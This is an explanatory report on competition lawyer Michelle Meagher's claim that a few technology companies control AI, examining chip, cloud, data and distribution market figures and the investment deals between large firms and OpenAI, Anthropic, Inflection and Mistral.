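# Michelle Meagher's argument that a few technology companies control AI

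## What Meagher argues and the view of monopoly behind it

Michelle Meagher is a British competition lawyer who campaigns against concentrated corporate power. Competition law, which Americans call antitrust, is the set of rules that public authorities use to review mergers, pursue cartels and restrain companies that abuse a dominant position. Meagher practised it early in her career and has since argued that it fails to restrain powerful companies. Her view implies that Microsoft, Google, Amazon, Meta and Nvidia control what AI developers cannot do without, and that their deals with AI start-ups extend their existing dominance into a new industry. Organisations that she co-founded or works with have written most of the case for this claim. She does not seem to have published a full version under her own name, so a reader has to reconstruct her part in it from her general theory of monopoly.

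Bologa (2026) reported in *AI Antitrust* at the start of December that regulators in Europe and the United States are investigating the risk of monopoly in key parts of the AI industry.

### From competition lawyer to critic

Meagher worked for the law firms Linklaters and Allen & Overy, for the Office of Fair Trading (then Britain's competition authority) and the American Federal Trade Commission, and for the International Finance Corporation, part of the World Bank Group. In *In Conversation with Michelle Meagher*, an interview with Equitable Growth, an American research centre on inequality, she described herself as a former "teenage Thatcherite" who assumed that more competition was better. She began to doubt this in 2013 while, according to her book, she was calculating market shares and the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the usual measure of concentration. The index adds up the squares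 of all the firms' percentage shares, so five equal firms give 5 × 20² = 2,000 and a single seller gives 10,000. She concluded that unrestrained competition can do harm, and that the large profession devoted to protecting competition was failing to keep markets competitive even by its own measures.

The book, *Competition Is Killing Us* (2020), opens with another event of 2013, the collapse of a garment factory in Dhaka that killed more than 1,000 workers. Meagher uses it to connect competition policy with corporate governance, the rules on how companies are run and for whom. Managers who must maximise returns to shareholders have a motive to escape competition by monopolising a market and to push costs onto workers, suppliers or the environment, which economists call externalising costs. A competition authority that looks only at low shop prices may count the result as efficiency.

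In late 2020 the American anti-monopoly writer Barry Lynn sent Meagher an article by Nicholas Shaxson, a journalist who writes on tax havens. Meagher and Shaxson set up the Balanced Economy Project with John Christensen, a co-founder of the Tax Justice Network, to build an anti-monopoly movement outside the United States. Its newsletter appeared in March 2021, as the Tax Justice Network's *A new anti-monopoly initiative opens today* (2021) records. Meagher is also a senior policy fellow at University College London and, according to SOMO's *Michelle Meagher*, a senior fellow on monopoly and corporate governance at SOMO, a Dutch research centre on multinational companies.

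### The AI stack

An AI product such as a chatbot depends on several layers of supply, which the industry calls the AI stack. The bottom layer is specialised chips, the field in which Nvidia became known. The next is cloud computing. Amazon, Microsoft and Google run data centres full of these chips and rent out the processing power, called compute, to developers. Developers also need data, which includes the text, images and code that a model learns from. They use compute and data to train a foundation model, a large model that they or their customers can adapt to many uses. The last layer is distribution, the channels that bring the model to users, including app stores, phones, search engines and office software.

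One company can operate at several layers, which economists call vertical integration. Microsoft did this with Copilot, a coding assistant that GitHub, Microsoft's code-sharing site, sold. Copilot ran on Codex, a programming model that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had trained on public code stored at GitHub. Microsoft had funded OpenAI and supplied the computing through its cloud service, Azure.

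Campaigners disagree about which companies belong in the dominant group. SOMO's *Prevent Big Tech's takeover of genAI* names Microsoft, Google, Nvidia and Amazon. *How our AI & Market Power Fellows are fighting back*, by Vera Franz, an adviser to charitable funders, lists Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta, but also reports an analysis by SOMO's Margarida Silva in which the winners are Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Nvidia. Other texts add Apple. Microsoft, Google and Amazon, the three big cloud providers, are on every list. Nvidia is included because of its chips, and Meta mainly because of its social networks' data and audience, so a finding about one company may not hold for the others.

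### The argument step by step

The argument begins with the scarcity of what companies need to build AI. SOMO identifies data, computation and talent as three barriers that keep newcomers out. Large technology companies already hold data from many related services, and better data makes better products, which attract more users, who produce more data. These companies also own the server farms. Skilled researchers are few and expensive, which favours employers with large cash reserves. The Open Markets Institute's *AI in the Public Interest* (2023) similarly concluded, a year after ChatGPT's release, that a handful of companies had already positioned themselves to control the technology's future.

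Start-ups must therefore go to these companies. SOMO describes the usual bargain as computing capacity in exchange for shares in the start-up or an exclusive licence to its models. Part of the investor's money can then come back to it as payment for cloud services. The size of that part matters because an investment made mostly in computing credits costs the investor less than its headline value and ties the recipient more closely to the investor. When Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) looked at Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI, seven organisations, including the Balanced Economy Project, asked it to find out how much of the investment consisted of compute, and at what price. The freedom-of-expression group ARTICLE 19 published their request as *Submission to CMA on Microsoft-OpenAI "partnership" merger inquiry* (2024).

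The next claim is that such deals turn possible rivals into dependants. The signatories thought this could happen in several ways. A start-up tied to one cloud provider cannot easily switch to another, the provider may learn about its technical and commercial operations, and the investor may steer it away from products that would compete with the investor's own. An investor may also stop developing a product because it can use the start-up's instead, which lawyers call a reverse killer acquisition. The signatories asked whether Microsoft's retirement of its voice assistant Cortana was an example, but the dates alone don't show whether it was.

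The French start-up Mistral shows how hard this step is to prove. It had built its reputation on open models, which anyone may download and modify. In February 2024, it released a closed model, Mistral Large, on the same day that Microsoft announced a €15 million investment in the company. In ARTICLE 19's *CMA's invitation to comment on AI partnerships and other arrangements* (2024), a second coalition took the timing as a sign of Microsoft's influence. But a company that needs revenue has its own reasons to sell its best model rather than give it away, and SOMO notes that Mistral also offered the model through its own platform. The coalition granted that the partnership might well help Mistral improve its products and earn more.

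Meagher concludes from this dependence that dominance in older markets carries over into AI. A company with an operating system, an office suite and a cloud business can place a partner's model in all of them, while rivals without such channels must pay for access to users. The May 2024 coalition pointed to Google, which spent more than $20 billion a year on partnerships and exclusive deals in search. The same worry now extends to AI agents, programs that carry out tasks for a user, such as booking a restaurant. Colville (2026) warns in *The Next Big Tech Monopoly Could Be Your Personal AI Agent* that a few companies could come to control these agents, and through them how consumers reach other businesses.

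In June 2019 Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, wrote to its chief executive, Satya Nadella, that the company was "multiple years behind the competition" in the scale of its machine learning. Nadella replied that this was why he wanted to invest in OpenAI. The coalition cites the exchange as evidence that Microsoft bought what it had failed to build. The exchange is also evidence that Microsoft's vast cloud business, data and distribution did not by themselves produce a leading model. These inputs may be necessary but not sufficient, in which case a start-up with rare skills has something to bargain with.

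### Who has said what

Meagher herself comes closest to the subject in *A $20bn Search Engine w/ Michelle Meagher*, an episode of the podcast Computer Says Maybe. It was recorded after an American court ruled in August 2024 that Google had illegally maintained its search monopoly. She discussed the cases against the company and compared monopolies to an octopus arm-wrestling itself. *The Neo-Brandeisian Movement Must Build an Informational Infrastructure* (Meagher, 2025), her March 2025 article for ProMarket, a competition-policy site at the University of Chicago, is about the future of the anti-monopoly movement. It refers to technology companies mainly for their fines and their hold on social media, and does not mention AI. Neither does the Equitable Growth conversation or *We need to reclaim the word monopoly*, an undated interview with the German foundation Schöpflin Stiftung.

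The Balanced Economy Project has gone further, signing the January 2024 submission and backing the one in May. The May document lists the Project as "supporting" and notes that it did not seek the formal status of an interested party, but the Project's own *Civil society submission to the UK's CMA on dangerous AI partnerships* describes the Project as a co-signatory. Meagher has a looser connection to LobbyControl's *Beyond Big Tech* (2024), a white paper on breaking up the technology giants. Joe Westby drafted it, and it thanks Meagher among about two dozen experts.

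| Who | Text | Subject | Meagher's role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meagher | Meagher, March 2025; interviews with Equitable Growth and Schöpflin Stiftung; Computer Says Maybe | Corporate power in general; the Google search case | Author or speaker |
| Balanced Economy Project | Joint submissions published by ARTICLE 19, January and May 2024 | Microsoft's deals with OpenAI, Inflection and Mistral; Amazon's with Anthropic | Co-founder of a supporting organisation |
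| SOMO | SOMO, undated | Concentration across the AI stack | Senior fellow; no credit as author |
| Joe Westby and contributors | LobbyControl, September 2024 | Breaking up large technology companies and building public alternatives | Thanked as an expert |

These groups overlap. The Balanced Economy Project lists SOMO's executive director among its people, and staff of SOMO, ARTICLE 19 and the Open Markets Institute all contributed to the white paper. Their agreement is the common position of a coalition and should not count as several independent findings.

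### Monopoly as the power to structure society

Meagher uses the word "monopoly" much more broadly than its ordinary sense of a single seller. She told the Schöpflin foundation that the power of monopolies "is the power to structure our societies", and that market share does not capture it. As a legal person, a corporation holds rights to earn profits, push costs onto others, speak in politics and go on existing, and it can extend these rights far into the future. As these rights accumulate, she argues, people come to live under arrangements that companies made and that voters can no longer easily change. The Balanced Economy Project defines the word just as broadly, and counts Amazon as having monopoly power even though it has many competitors.

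This is why AI fits her theory so readily. A company that decides which developers get compute, and on what terms, influences which kinds of AI get built, whatever its share of chatbot sales. But the theory is so broad that it is hard to say what would count as evidence against it. Even strong competition among AI developers would not, since the theory allows a monopolist to have competitors.

Meagher blames her former profession for part of the problem. She came to see the "busy industry" of competition lawyers, consultants and even regulators as a cover for the consolidation of corporate power. She criticises the effects of this system more than the motives of the people in it. She accepts that many of her opponents favour business on principle, though she adds that others are paid to do so. Her own evidence is incomplete. She pointed Equitable Growth to rising concentration and mark-ups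 (the gap between what a product costs to make and what it sells for), but said that data on concentration were poorer outside the United States and asked for research to establish the link between monopoly and inequality.

Meagher's argument rests on the view that the law creates corporations and can therefore limit them. In a 2025 article, she notes that early American charters confined a company to stated lines of business, which discouraged vertical integration, and that Pennsylvania's first general law of incorporation allowed companies to exist for only 20 years. Today the law mostly regulates how companies behave, not how large they become. She considers this too weak for the largest companies, which could reportedly have paid all the 2024 fines against Big Tech in under three weeks, and wants fixed limits instead.

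### The consumer-welfare standard and its defence

Meagher mainly criticizes the consumer-welfare standard, which has guided American antitrust since the late 1970s and has also influenced Europe. Under this standard, an authority asks whether a merger or business practice leaves consumers worse off, chiefly through higher prices or lower output. The jurist Robert Bork and other Chicago School scholars promoted it in place of an older concern with concentrated power. Meagher objects that the standard replaces competition with consumer welfare, and consumer welfare with price, so that the original aim is lost and low prices count as proof that a market is competitive. A company that squeezes its suppliers or workers can easily pass the test.

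Defenders of the standard have a better case than this summary allows, because it covers quality as well as price and facts can show when enforcers or companies are wrong. Project DISCO's *The Curse of Tradeoffs*, from the blog of a technology-industry association, notes that if a merger fails to bring the promised benefits, companies proposing similar deals later must explain why theirs would turn out differently. A test of "power" can't be checked this way unless someone specifies how to measure power. An authority applying the standard to Mistral would weigh better and cheaper models against any harm to competition in cloud computing, whereas Meagher would consider the growth in Microsoft's reach a harm in itself.

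A second defence is that courts lack the information to balance many social goods well, and that a judge who weighs prices against democracy and the fate of small firms can justify almost any result. Law & Liberty's *The Rotten Roots of Neo-Brandeisian Antitrust* argues that Louis Brandeis, the Supreme Court justice from whom the "neo-Brandeisian" movement takes its name, was wrong to believe that courts could do such balancing. This is a serious objection to much of the movement, but it barely applies to Meagher. She too distrusts open-ended inquiries, even into "power", because she expects companies to subvert them, so she prefers rules that leave little to weigh. She still needs to address the useful mergers and investments that such rules would also stop.

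The Balanced Economy Project's *The Counterbalance* replies that the standard has failed by its own measure, since average mark-ups worldwide rose from 10 per cent above production costs in the 1980s to 60 per cent. If the figures are right, they are troubling, but a worldwide average cannot show how much of the rise lenient merger policy caused. A stronger objection is that the standard deals poorly with future harm. When a large company ties up a start-up that might have become its rival in ten years, prices do not rise today, and many AI products are free to use.

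On AI, though, the coalition did not ask the CMA to abandon the standard. The January 2024 signatories warned of higher prices, less choice and less innovation, all of which a conventional enforcer would recognise as harms. This fit one of the Project's founding aims, which Meagher described to Equitable Growth: to help civil society raise its concerns in language that competition authorities can accept. A reader can therefore reject her theory of the corporation and still find the case about AI persuasive, if the companies do control the inputs and the deals do bind the start-ups.

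## Market data on chips, cloud, data and distribution

The evidence that a few companies control AI's inputs varies greatly by market. Nvidia dominates chips. Amazon, Microsoft and Google together hold about 60 per cent of the cloud infrastructure market and compete with one another. There are no published market shares for data. Campaigners also tend to conflate concentration, dependence and control. A market is concentrated when a few sellers make most of the sales. A buyer is dependent when it cannot easily do without a supplier. A supplier has control when it can decide what a buyer does, such as which models the buyer builds or whom it sells them to. Meagher's argument depends on showing control, but most of the available figures measure concentration.

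### Chips

Estimates of Nvidia's share of AI chips run from about 60 to 95 per cent. SOMO's *The real winners of the AI Race* gives 80 to 95 per cent, and Huxiu's *英伟达，“护城河”遭围攻* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site, gives about 90. cep's *Competition in GenAI*, a think-tank paper, gives up to 92 per cent for graphics processing units (GPUs), the type of chip that Nvidia makes. But Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing power, puts Nvidia at just over 60 per cent of the total, and Hindustan Times' *Nvidia’s rivals, from AMD to Google* (2026) gave about 60 per cent in November.

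Estimates of Nvidia's share differ mostly because they count different things. A count of GPUs leaves out the chips that Google and Amazon design for their own data centres, while Epoch AI includes them. Nvidia's share of revenue is also higher than its share of computing power, because it charges more for the same computing power. Epoch AI prices Nvidia's H100 at about $25,000 and Google's TPU v5p, which has a little under half the rated computing power, at about $6,000. Google therefore pays roughly half as much for the same capacity.

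Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* converts every chip into "H100-equivalents". It divides the 8-bit operations a chip can perform per second by the H100's figure, then multiplies by the number of chips, so a million of Google's TPUv7 chips count as 2.3 million H100s. The speeds are theoretical, and the chip counts are estimates. For Nvidia, Epoch AI divides revenue by estimated prices, which gave 2.54 million Blackwell-generation chips up to October 2025. Nvidia's chief executive had put the number at 3 million. Epoch AI estimates Google's chip count from the revenue of Broadcom, which supplies the chips, and is least confident in its numbers for Amazon. Most of its ranges span a factor of two. Nvidia would still be well ahead even if Google's count were wrong by that much.

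Nvidia's rivals are growing fast. Google and Amazon have begun selling their own chips to other companies, and Amazon's chief executive said its chip business would bring in more than $25 billion a year if it stood alone, according to CFi.CN's *AI万亿芯片市场爆发 英伟达面临云巨头自研围堵* (2026). OpenAI has designed a chip with Broadcom, and about 150 companies are developing others. Nvidia nevertheless reported data-centre revenue of $107.6 billion for its latest quarter, up 110 per cent in a year. Huxiu adds that Google and Amazon still spend most of their capital budgets on Nvidia's products. Chen (2026), in *Nvidia reportedly tightens grip on AI inference market despite growing competition*, describes Nvidia's dominance as spreading from training to inference, the running of finished models, where rivals had hoped to do better. Part of the reason is CUDA, Nvidia's software for its chips, which makes it hard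 for developers to switch to other chips.

China is an exception. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) found that Huawei had overtaken Nvidia there as the leading source of AI computing power. Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market* reports that analysts expect Chinese designs to take nearly all of that market. American export controls caused much of this shift, so it is weak evidence of how easily a competitor could displace Nvidia elsewhere.

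Nvidia's most serious challengers outside China are Google and Amazon. If they succeed, Nvidia will lose some power to two other companies on Meagher's list. That would matter a lot to a start-up looking for a cheaper chip, but it would hardly weaken her broader argument.

### Cloud computing

*Cloud Market Share Q3* (Haranas, 2026) reports the newest figures from the market-research firm Synergy Research Group. In the third quarter of 2026, Amazon had 26 per cent of spending on cloud infrastructure, Microsoft 19 per cent and Google 16 per cent, together 61 per cent of a $168 billion market. Synergy bases its estimates largely on company earnings. According to TechInsights' *Cloud Market Growth Rate Rises Again in Q3; Biggest Ever Sequential Increase*, the estimates cover rented processing and storage, platforms for building software, and private clouds that a provider hosts. They measure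 spending by customers, so they exclude the computing that companies run for themselves, and they do not give separate shares for AI.

The combined share of the three largest cloud providers has barely moved. Synergy Research Group's *Cloud Market Share Trends* (2025) puts it at 61 per cent in the third quarter of 2023, 62 per cent a year later and 63 per cent in the third quarter of 2025. CRN's *Cloud Market Share Q2 2026* gives 67 per cent, but this looks like a mistake, since the three shares it lists add up to 63. The individual shares have changed more, with Amazon losing three percentage points over the past year and Google gaining three.

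Synergy's latest market shares give cloud infrastructure a Herfindahl-Hirschman index of about 1,350, below the 1,800 threshold for a highly concentrated market in the 2023 American merger guidelines. By this measure, cloud computing is not close to a monopoly. Nvidia's share alone would put chips at 3,600 on Epoch AI's estimate and 8,100 on Huxiu's. Meagher came to distrust such measures, and her distrust would be justified for cloud computing, because a customer that has already built its systems on one cloud has less choice than the index implies. SOMO cites the French competition authority's finding that the big providers attract customers with free credits and make it expensive and technically difficult to leave.

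New providers have also appeared. SpaceX, which bought Elon Musk's AI company xAI this year, now has 3 per cent of the market, and CoreWeave, a specialist in AI computing, has 2 per cent. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, also has 2 per cent, but its share is weak evidence of independence because it rents nearly all its hardware from other companies on the list. Synergy's chief analyst expects many of the newcomers to struggle to make a profit and some to merge.

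Ownership of AI hardware is more concentrated than cloud sales, and is becoming more concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. Its newsletter gave a share of about two-thirds, up from about 60 per cent, so the exact level is uncertain, but both estimates show a rise. Google alone has about a quarter. The group includes Oracle, which is on none of the campaigners' lists, but not Nvidia, because it sells its chips rather than keeping them.

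An AI company can use much more hardware than it owns. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI used the equivalent of 1.74 million H100 chips, Google DeepMind (Google's AI laboratory) 1.58 million and Anthropic 1.19 million. The ranges for OpenAI and Google DeepMind overlap, so either may have been ahead. OpenAI owned very little hardware but had about as much to use as the laboratory of Google, the largest owner. Depending on cloud providers did not keep OpenAI small, but it did mean that OpenAI needed their agreement to grow.

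### Data and distribution

Companies rarely sell their most valuable data, so there is no market in which to measure a share. Google has search queries and YouTube, Meta has Facebook and Instagram, Microsoft has GitHub and LinkedIn, and Amazon has shopping records. It is hard to tell how much this data improves a model. OpenAI and Anthropic built leading models without owning a social network or an established search engine, and Meta, with two of the largest social networks, has not caught up with them. The best test would be to train the same model with and without the private data, but the companies have little reason to publish the result.

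SOMO points instead to the workers who label and clean data. Amazon started Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for such work, in 2005, and Meta agreed in 2025 to buy 49 per cent of Scale AI, a large labelling company. Developers can still hire other labelling firms, so neither move closes the market. The case for dominance is weakest on data, mostly because there is little evidence either way.

Distribution is easier to observe. Google's Android and Apple's iOS run nearly all smartphones, Microsoft's Windows runs most desktop computers, Google dominates search, and Microsoft and Google sell the main office suites. OpenAI owned none of these and still reached around a billion users, which is the best evidence that newcomers can reach the public without the large companies' help. The same may not be true of AI agents. A chatbot needs only a website, but an agent must act inside other companies'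 apps and operating systems, and an operating system's owner can give its own agent better access.

Business customers often buy models through their cloud provider. Amazon, Microsoft and Google each run a marketplace for models, including ones from outside developers. SOMO describes how the European Parliament came to use Claude for its historical archives. According to the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, the Parliament considered only models on Amazon's cloud because the EU institutions already had a contract with Amazon. This helped Anthropic, which develops Claude, but excluded developers outside Amazon's marketplace regardless of how good their models were.

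### SOMO's count of dependent start-ups

SOMO tried to measure dependence directly by tracing the suppliers of the 12 most valuable generative-AI start-ups, companies whose models produce text, images, code or other content. Eleven used Nvidia chips, ten relied on Amazon, Microsoft or Google for infrastructure, and nine sold their models through those companies' platforms. Margarida Silva, not Meagher, wrote the study. It came out on 7 July 2025, and Euronews (2025) reported it that day. European AI Fund's *Margarida Silva* dates it to July 2023, which cannot be right, because the study cites Nvidia's market value in June 2025.

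The sample includes Inflection and Adept, although Microsoft and Amazon had already hired most of their staff, so the ranking by value probably reflects an earlier period. These two are also among the three start-ups whose models were missing from the big platforms. Only the third, Germany's Aleph Alpha, had mostly avoided the large companies by choice, and it still bought from Nvidia. The figure of nine therefore understates the large companies' reach in this sample. But the most valuable start-ups tend to be those that train very large models and need the most compute, so the same proportions may not hold for smaller developers.

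Some AI companies have used alternatives to the large cloud providers. xAI built its own data centre in Memphis, and Hugging Face, best known for hosting open models, trained one called Bloom on a French public supercomputer. Both also used Amazon's cloud. SOMO concludes that the alternatives suit small projects or companies owned by the world's richest man. That is a fair reading of the sample, though S&P Global notes that OpenAI and Mistral have their own data-centre projects.

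The sample quickly became outdated. S&P Global (2026) found that three of the ten best-funded generative-AI start-ups at the beginning of 2024 had since gone bankrupt, lost their staff to a larger company or otherwise been hollowed out. Nvidia has agreed to buy Hugging Face, according to secwatch.observer's summary of a company filing, *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). xAI, which is part of SpaceX, now rents computing power to Anthropic and Google.

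SOMO's count shows that nearly all these start-ups bought from the same few companies, but not how much they needed to. A start-up that runs a tenth of its work on Amazon's cloud counts the same as one that runs all of it there, and the totals do not include prices, contract lengths or the cost of moving. Suppliers can also depend on their customers. Nvidia, for example, made $60.1 billion of its $107.6 billion in data-centre sales last quarter to cloud giants and other very large data-centre operators. To show control, SOMO would have to find cases in which a supplier changed what a start-up did. It does mention some contract terms of this kind, such as Microsoft's exclusive right to sell access to OpenAI's models through its cloud, but the three headline numbers do not measure them.

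### The five companies compared

The table uses Synergy's cloud shares for the third quarter of 2026. In its work on foundation models, Britain's CMA lists six leading companies rather than five, adding Apple.

| Company | AI chips | Cloud | Data of its own | Foundation models | Route to users |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Leader | Small | Little from consumers | Some, mostly open | Sells to developers and cloud providers |
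| Amazon | Own chips, also for customers | 26%, first | Shopping | Own, plus Anthropic's on its platform | Cloud marketplace, Alexa, online shop |
| Microsoft | Own chips, in small numbers | 19%, second | GitHub, LinkedIn | Own, plus OpenAI's | Windows, Office, cloud marketplace |
| Google | Own chips, also for customers | 16%, third | Search, YouTube | Among the leaders | Search, Android, office software, cloud marketplace |
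| Meta | Own chips, in small numbers | Sells little | Facebook, Instagram | Own, behind the leaders | Facebook, Instagram, WhatsApp |
| Apple (on the CMA's list) | Mainly for its own devices | Does not rent out AI computing | Device and app use | Own, behind the leaders | iPhone, App Store |

No company leads at every layer. Google comes much closer than the others to being a vertically integrated AI company, with its own chips, a large cloud, a leading model and several routes to users. Meta fits that description worst. It is one of the largest owners of AI hardware, but few start-ups depend on it for computing, and it rents some capacity from other clouds. An argument that "five companies" control what developers need applies to Nvidia and three cloud providers, while Meta and Apple matter for access to consumers.

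### What rivalry between models can prove

A sceptic can point out that OpenAI and Anthropic, neither of which is among the five, make some of the strongest models. The best open models come from Chinese companies and trail the leaders by only some months. Yet Epoch AI estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. The estimate leaves out smuggled chips and capacity rented abroad, so the true figure is higher, but these companies' success is still hard to reconcile with the idea that whoever owns the hardware decides who can compete. A business that dislikes one developer's terms can also download an open model and run it on whichever cloud is cheapest.

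Silva would reply that the business still needs a cloud. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released models that challenged OpenAI's, OpenAI's partner Microsoft rushed to host them. Microsoft later agreed to host xAI's models even while Musk was suing it. A cloud provider can earn money whichever model wins, so fierce competition among developers may leave their cloud providers unaffected. When Aleph Alpha gave up on large models, its chief executive complained that the technology giants could use models to strengthen their other products and did not need a return on the models themselves, whereas a start-up did. He had an obvious interest in blaming the giants, but the financial difference he described is real.

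This reply is right about Nvidia but less convincing about the cloud. A provider that profits from every model has a reason to serve every developer, and a developer that can choose among Amazon, Microsoft and Google has some bargaining power. Anthropic rents from both Google and Amazon, and OpenAI rents from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave. Having several suppliers limits what any one of them can demand, though it does not make either company independent.

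Huxiu puts Nvidia's margin at about 75 per cent, some 20 percentage points above its nearest competitor's. That suggests market power, but a shortage could also explain it, because the big cloud companies have been building data centres faster than chipmakers can fill them. If the margin stays that high after supply catches up, shortage will no longer explain it. Nvidia forecasts a slightly lower margin of 71 to 72 per cent for the next quarter, but the change is too small to show which explanation is right.

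The most useful figures on cloud providers would be how much work AI developers move between providers each year and what moving costs them. It would also help to know how Google divides its chips between its own laboratory and its competitors. An Epoch AI researcher guesses that DeepMind uses slightly under half of Google's computing power, and Google rents much of the rest to other companies. It would be good evidence of control if Google gave Anthropic less capacity, or charged it more, whenever Claude outperformed Google's own models. Anthropic would be dependent on Google but not controlled by it if it kept getting chips on the same terms as customers that do not compete with Google.

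## What the deals with OpenAI, Anthropic and Inflection gave the large companies

Contracts are better evidence of control than market shares, because they set out what an investor can demand. Deals with OpenAI or Anthropic gave Microsoft, Amazon and Google each a financial stake, a very large cloud customer and access to leading models. Microsoft also had exclusive rights over OpenAI for years, but OpenAI has since negotiated an end to most of them, and Amazon's and Google's shares in Anthropic carry no voting rights. The critics' strongest example is Inflection, a smaller start-up that gave up its chatbot after Microsoft hired most of its staff.

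### Microsoft and OpenAI

Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019, about another $1 billion in 2021 and up to $10 billion in 2023. The total had reached $13.75 billion by October 2024, according to the US Federal Trade Commission's staff report *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025). Microsoft received a right to part of OpenAI's future profits, reportedly capped at $92 billion. In the January 2024 submission that ARTICLE 19 published, civil-society groups described this as 49 per cent of profits once OpenAI had repaid its early investors. By May they were calling it a 49 per cent stake in the company, which is a stronger claim because a right to profits does not necessarily include voting rights.

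In return, OpenAI bought computing only from Microsoft. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI and Microsoft revise the terms of their AI partnership* (2026) dates this exclusivity to 2023, but OpenAI had announced in 2019 that Microsoft would become its "exclusive cloud provider". In 2020 Microsoft built a supercomputer that only OpenAI could use, and took an exclusive licence to GPT-3, a forerunner of the model behind ChatGPT.

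OpenAI has since recovered much of its freedom. American law professor Jonathan Barnett's *A “Minority Report” on Antitrust Policy in the Generative AI Ecosystem* (2026) describes how the cloud terms changed in 2025, and eWeek's *Microsoft and OpenAI Rewrote Their Marriage Contract* covers the April 2026 changes.

| Date | What OpenAI gained | What Microsoft kept or gained |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Use of other clouds when Microsoft declined to supply the capacity | First refusal on new capacity; exclusive right to sell OpenAI's models through its cloud |
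| October 2025 | Free choice of cloud; conversion into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose | A stake of about 27 per cent; OpenAI's promise to buy another $250 billion of Azure services |
| April 2026 | Right to sell all its products on any cloud; a cap on its payments to Microsoft | Non-exclusive licence to OpenAI's models until 2032; a share of OpenAI's revenue until 2030; first launch on Azure in most cases |

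OpenAI made concessions to Microsoft in return for these freedoms. When it gained the right to choose its cloud providers, it also committed to huge purchases from Microsoft. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Breaks Free From Exclusive AI Pact With Microsoft* (2026) reports that in April 2026 Microsoft gave up its exclusive right to sell OpenAI's products and, in exchange, stopped paying OpenAI a share of the revenue from those it resold. OpenAI (2026) still calls Microsoft its primary cloud partner.

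### Amazon, Google and Anthropic

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, at an offer price that valued the company at $1.5 trillion. In *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO*, Lichtenberg (2026) relied mostly on the final prospectus to compare what the two largest partners had paid with what they had received.

| | Amazon | Google |
|---|---|---|
| Money paid in | About $18 billion | About $33 billion |
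| Share of the company | 14.6%, without votes | 13.4%, without votes |
| Value at the offer price | About $161 billion | About $147 billion |
| Anthropic's minimum cloud spending | $110 billion, May 2026 to April 2036 | $121.3 billion, April 2026 to July 2033 |

The sums have grown quickly. By the time the FTC staff published their study in January 2025, Amazon had invested $8 billion in Anthropic and Google $2.55 billion, according to public reports. Amazon also holds notes that it could convert into more shares, but it has kept a cap on its ownership that limits conversion. Without the cap, it would own 23.6 per cent of the company.

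Amazon and Google cannot outvote Anthropic's founders on most shareholder matters, however much of the company they own. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the founders' company holds a single special share with 50.1 per cent of the votes on those matters, and an independent trust generally elects the majority of the board.

Google can also influence Anthropic through the terms of its investment. Fortune (2026) reported that in April 2026 Google promised Anthropic up to $40 billion more, with $10 billion immediately and the rest dependent on milestones. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, found that Google can tie the remaining $30 billion to revenue targets. An investor who pays by results can shape a company's priorities without a vote. But these targets would push Anthropic to sell more of Claude, which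 competes with Google's Gemini, so they hardly look like a way to hold back a rival.

Anthropic increasingly depends on its investors for sales. Sales of Claude through the cloud marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft made up about 44 per cent of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, up from 11 per cent in 2023. The providers keep a fee and can see Anthropic's prices and commercial terms on their platforms. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that these companies might put their own computing needs first, or use what they learned to compete with it. Lina Khan, who opened the FTC's inquiry when she chaired the agency, said in November that the stakes create "the deep kind of conflicts" that had worried regulators. Companies have to list risks in a prospectus, so Anthropic's warning does not show that any provider has done these things.

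### Investment that comes back as cloud spending

Amazon's first investment in Anthropic was $4 billion, and Anthropic committed to spend at least $4 billion on Amazon's cloud. Suppose, for illustration, that each dollar of cloud services costs Amazon 60 cents to supply. Amazon would get $4 billion back as cloud revenue and spend $2.4 billion providing the service. Its net spending would be $2.4 billion, but it would hold shares for which it nominally paid $4 billion. It could also report $4 billion in sales.

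This overstates Amazon's advantage if Anthropic would have bought the same services from it anyway, because Amazon would then have earned the $1.6 billion margin without investing. One provider said publicly that it made its investment and cloud decisions separately, but FTC staff found documents suggesting that several of the companies linked them. One provider also noted that if its partner ran out of money, it could resell the computing capacity or use it itself. It therefore risked less than the headline amount of its investment.

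Circular spending explains less about Anthropic's finances today. Anthropic has committed to spend at least $231 billion with Amazon and Google, about four and a half times the $51 billion they have invested in it, so most of the money will have to come from customers or other investors. Anthropic must pay even if it does not use the capacity, which makes the commitments a serious burden if its sales are lower than expected.

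### Microsoft and Inflection

Inflection had raised $1.3 billion, partly from Microsoft, and made Pi, a chatbot that competed with ChatGPT. In March 2024 Microsoft hired Inflection's chief executive, Mustafa Suleyman, its chief scientist, Karén Simonyan, and most of the other staff. In the May 2024 submission published by ARTICLE 19, the coalition reported that Microsoft paid $620 million for a non-exclusive licence to Inflection's models and $30 million to avoid legal claims over the hiring. *Big AI's 'reverse acqui-hire' deals get more scrutiny* (Meyer, 2024) describes the whole $650 million as licensing fees. The coalition also saw hints that the true cost exceeded $1 billion.

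Much of the money Microsoft paid probably compensated Inflection's owners for the loss of their business, though at half of what investors had put in. A company that hires a competitor's engineers does not usually pay the competitor hundreds of millions of dollars, and Microsoft had no obvious need for a licence at that price, since it could already use OpenAI's GPT-4.

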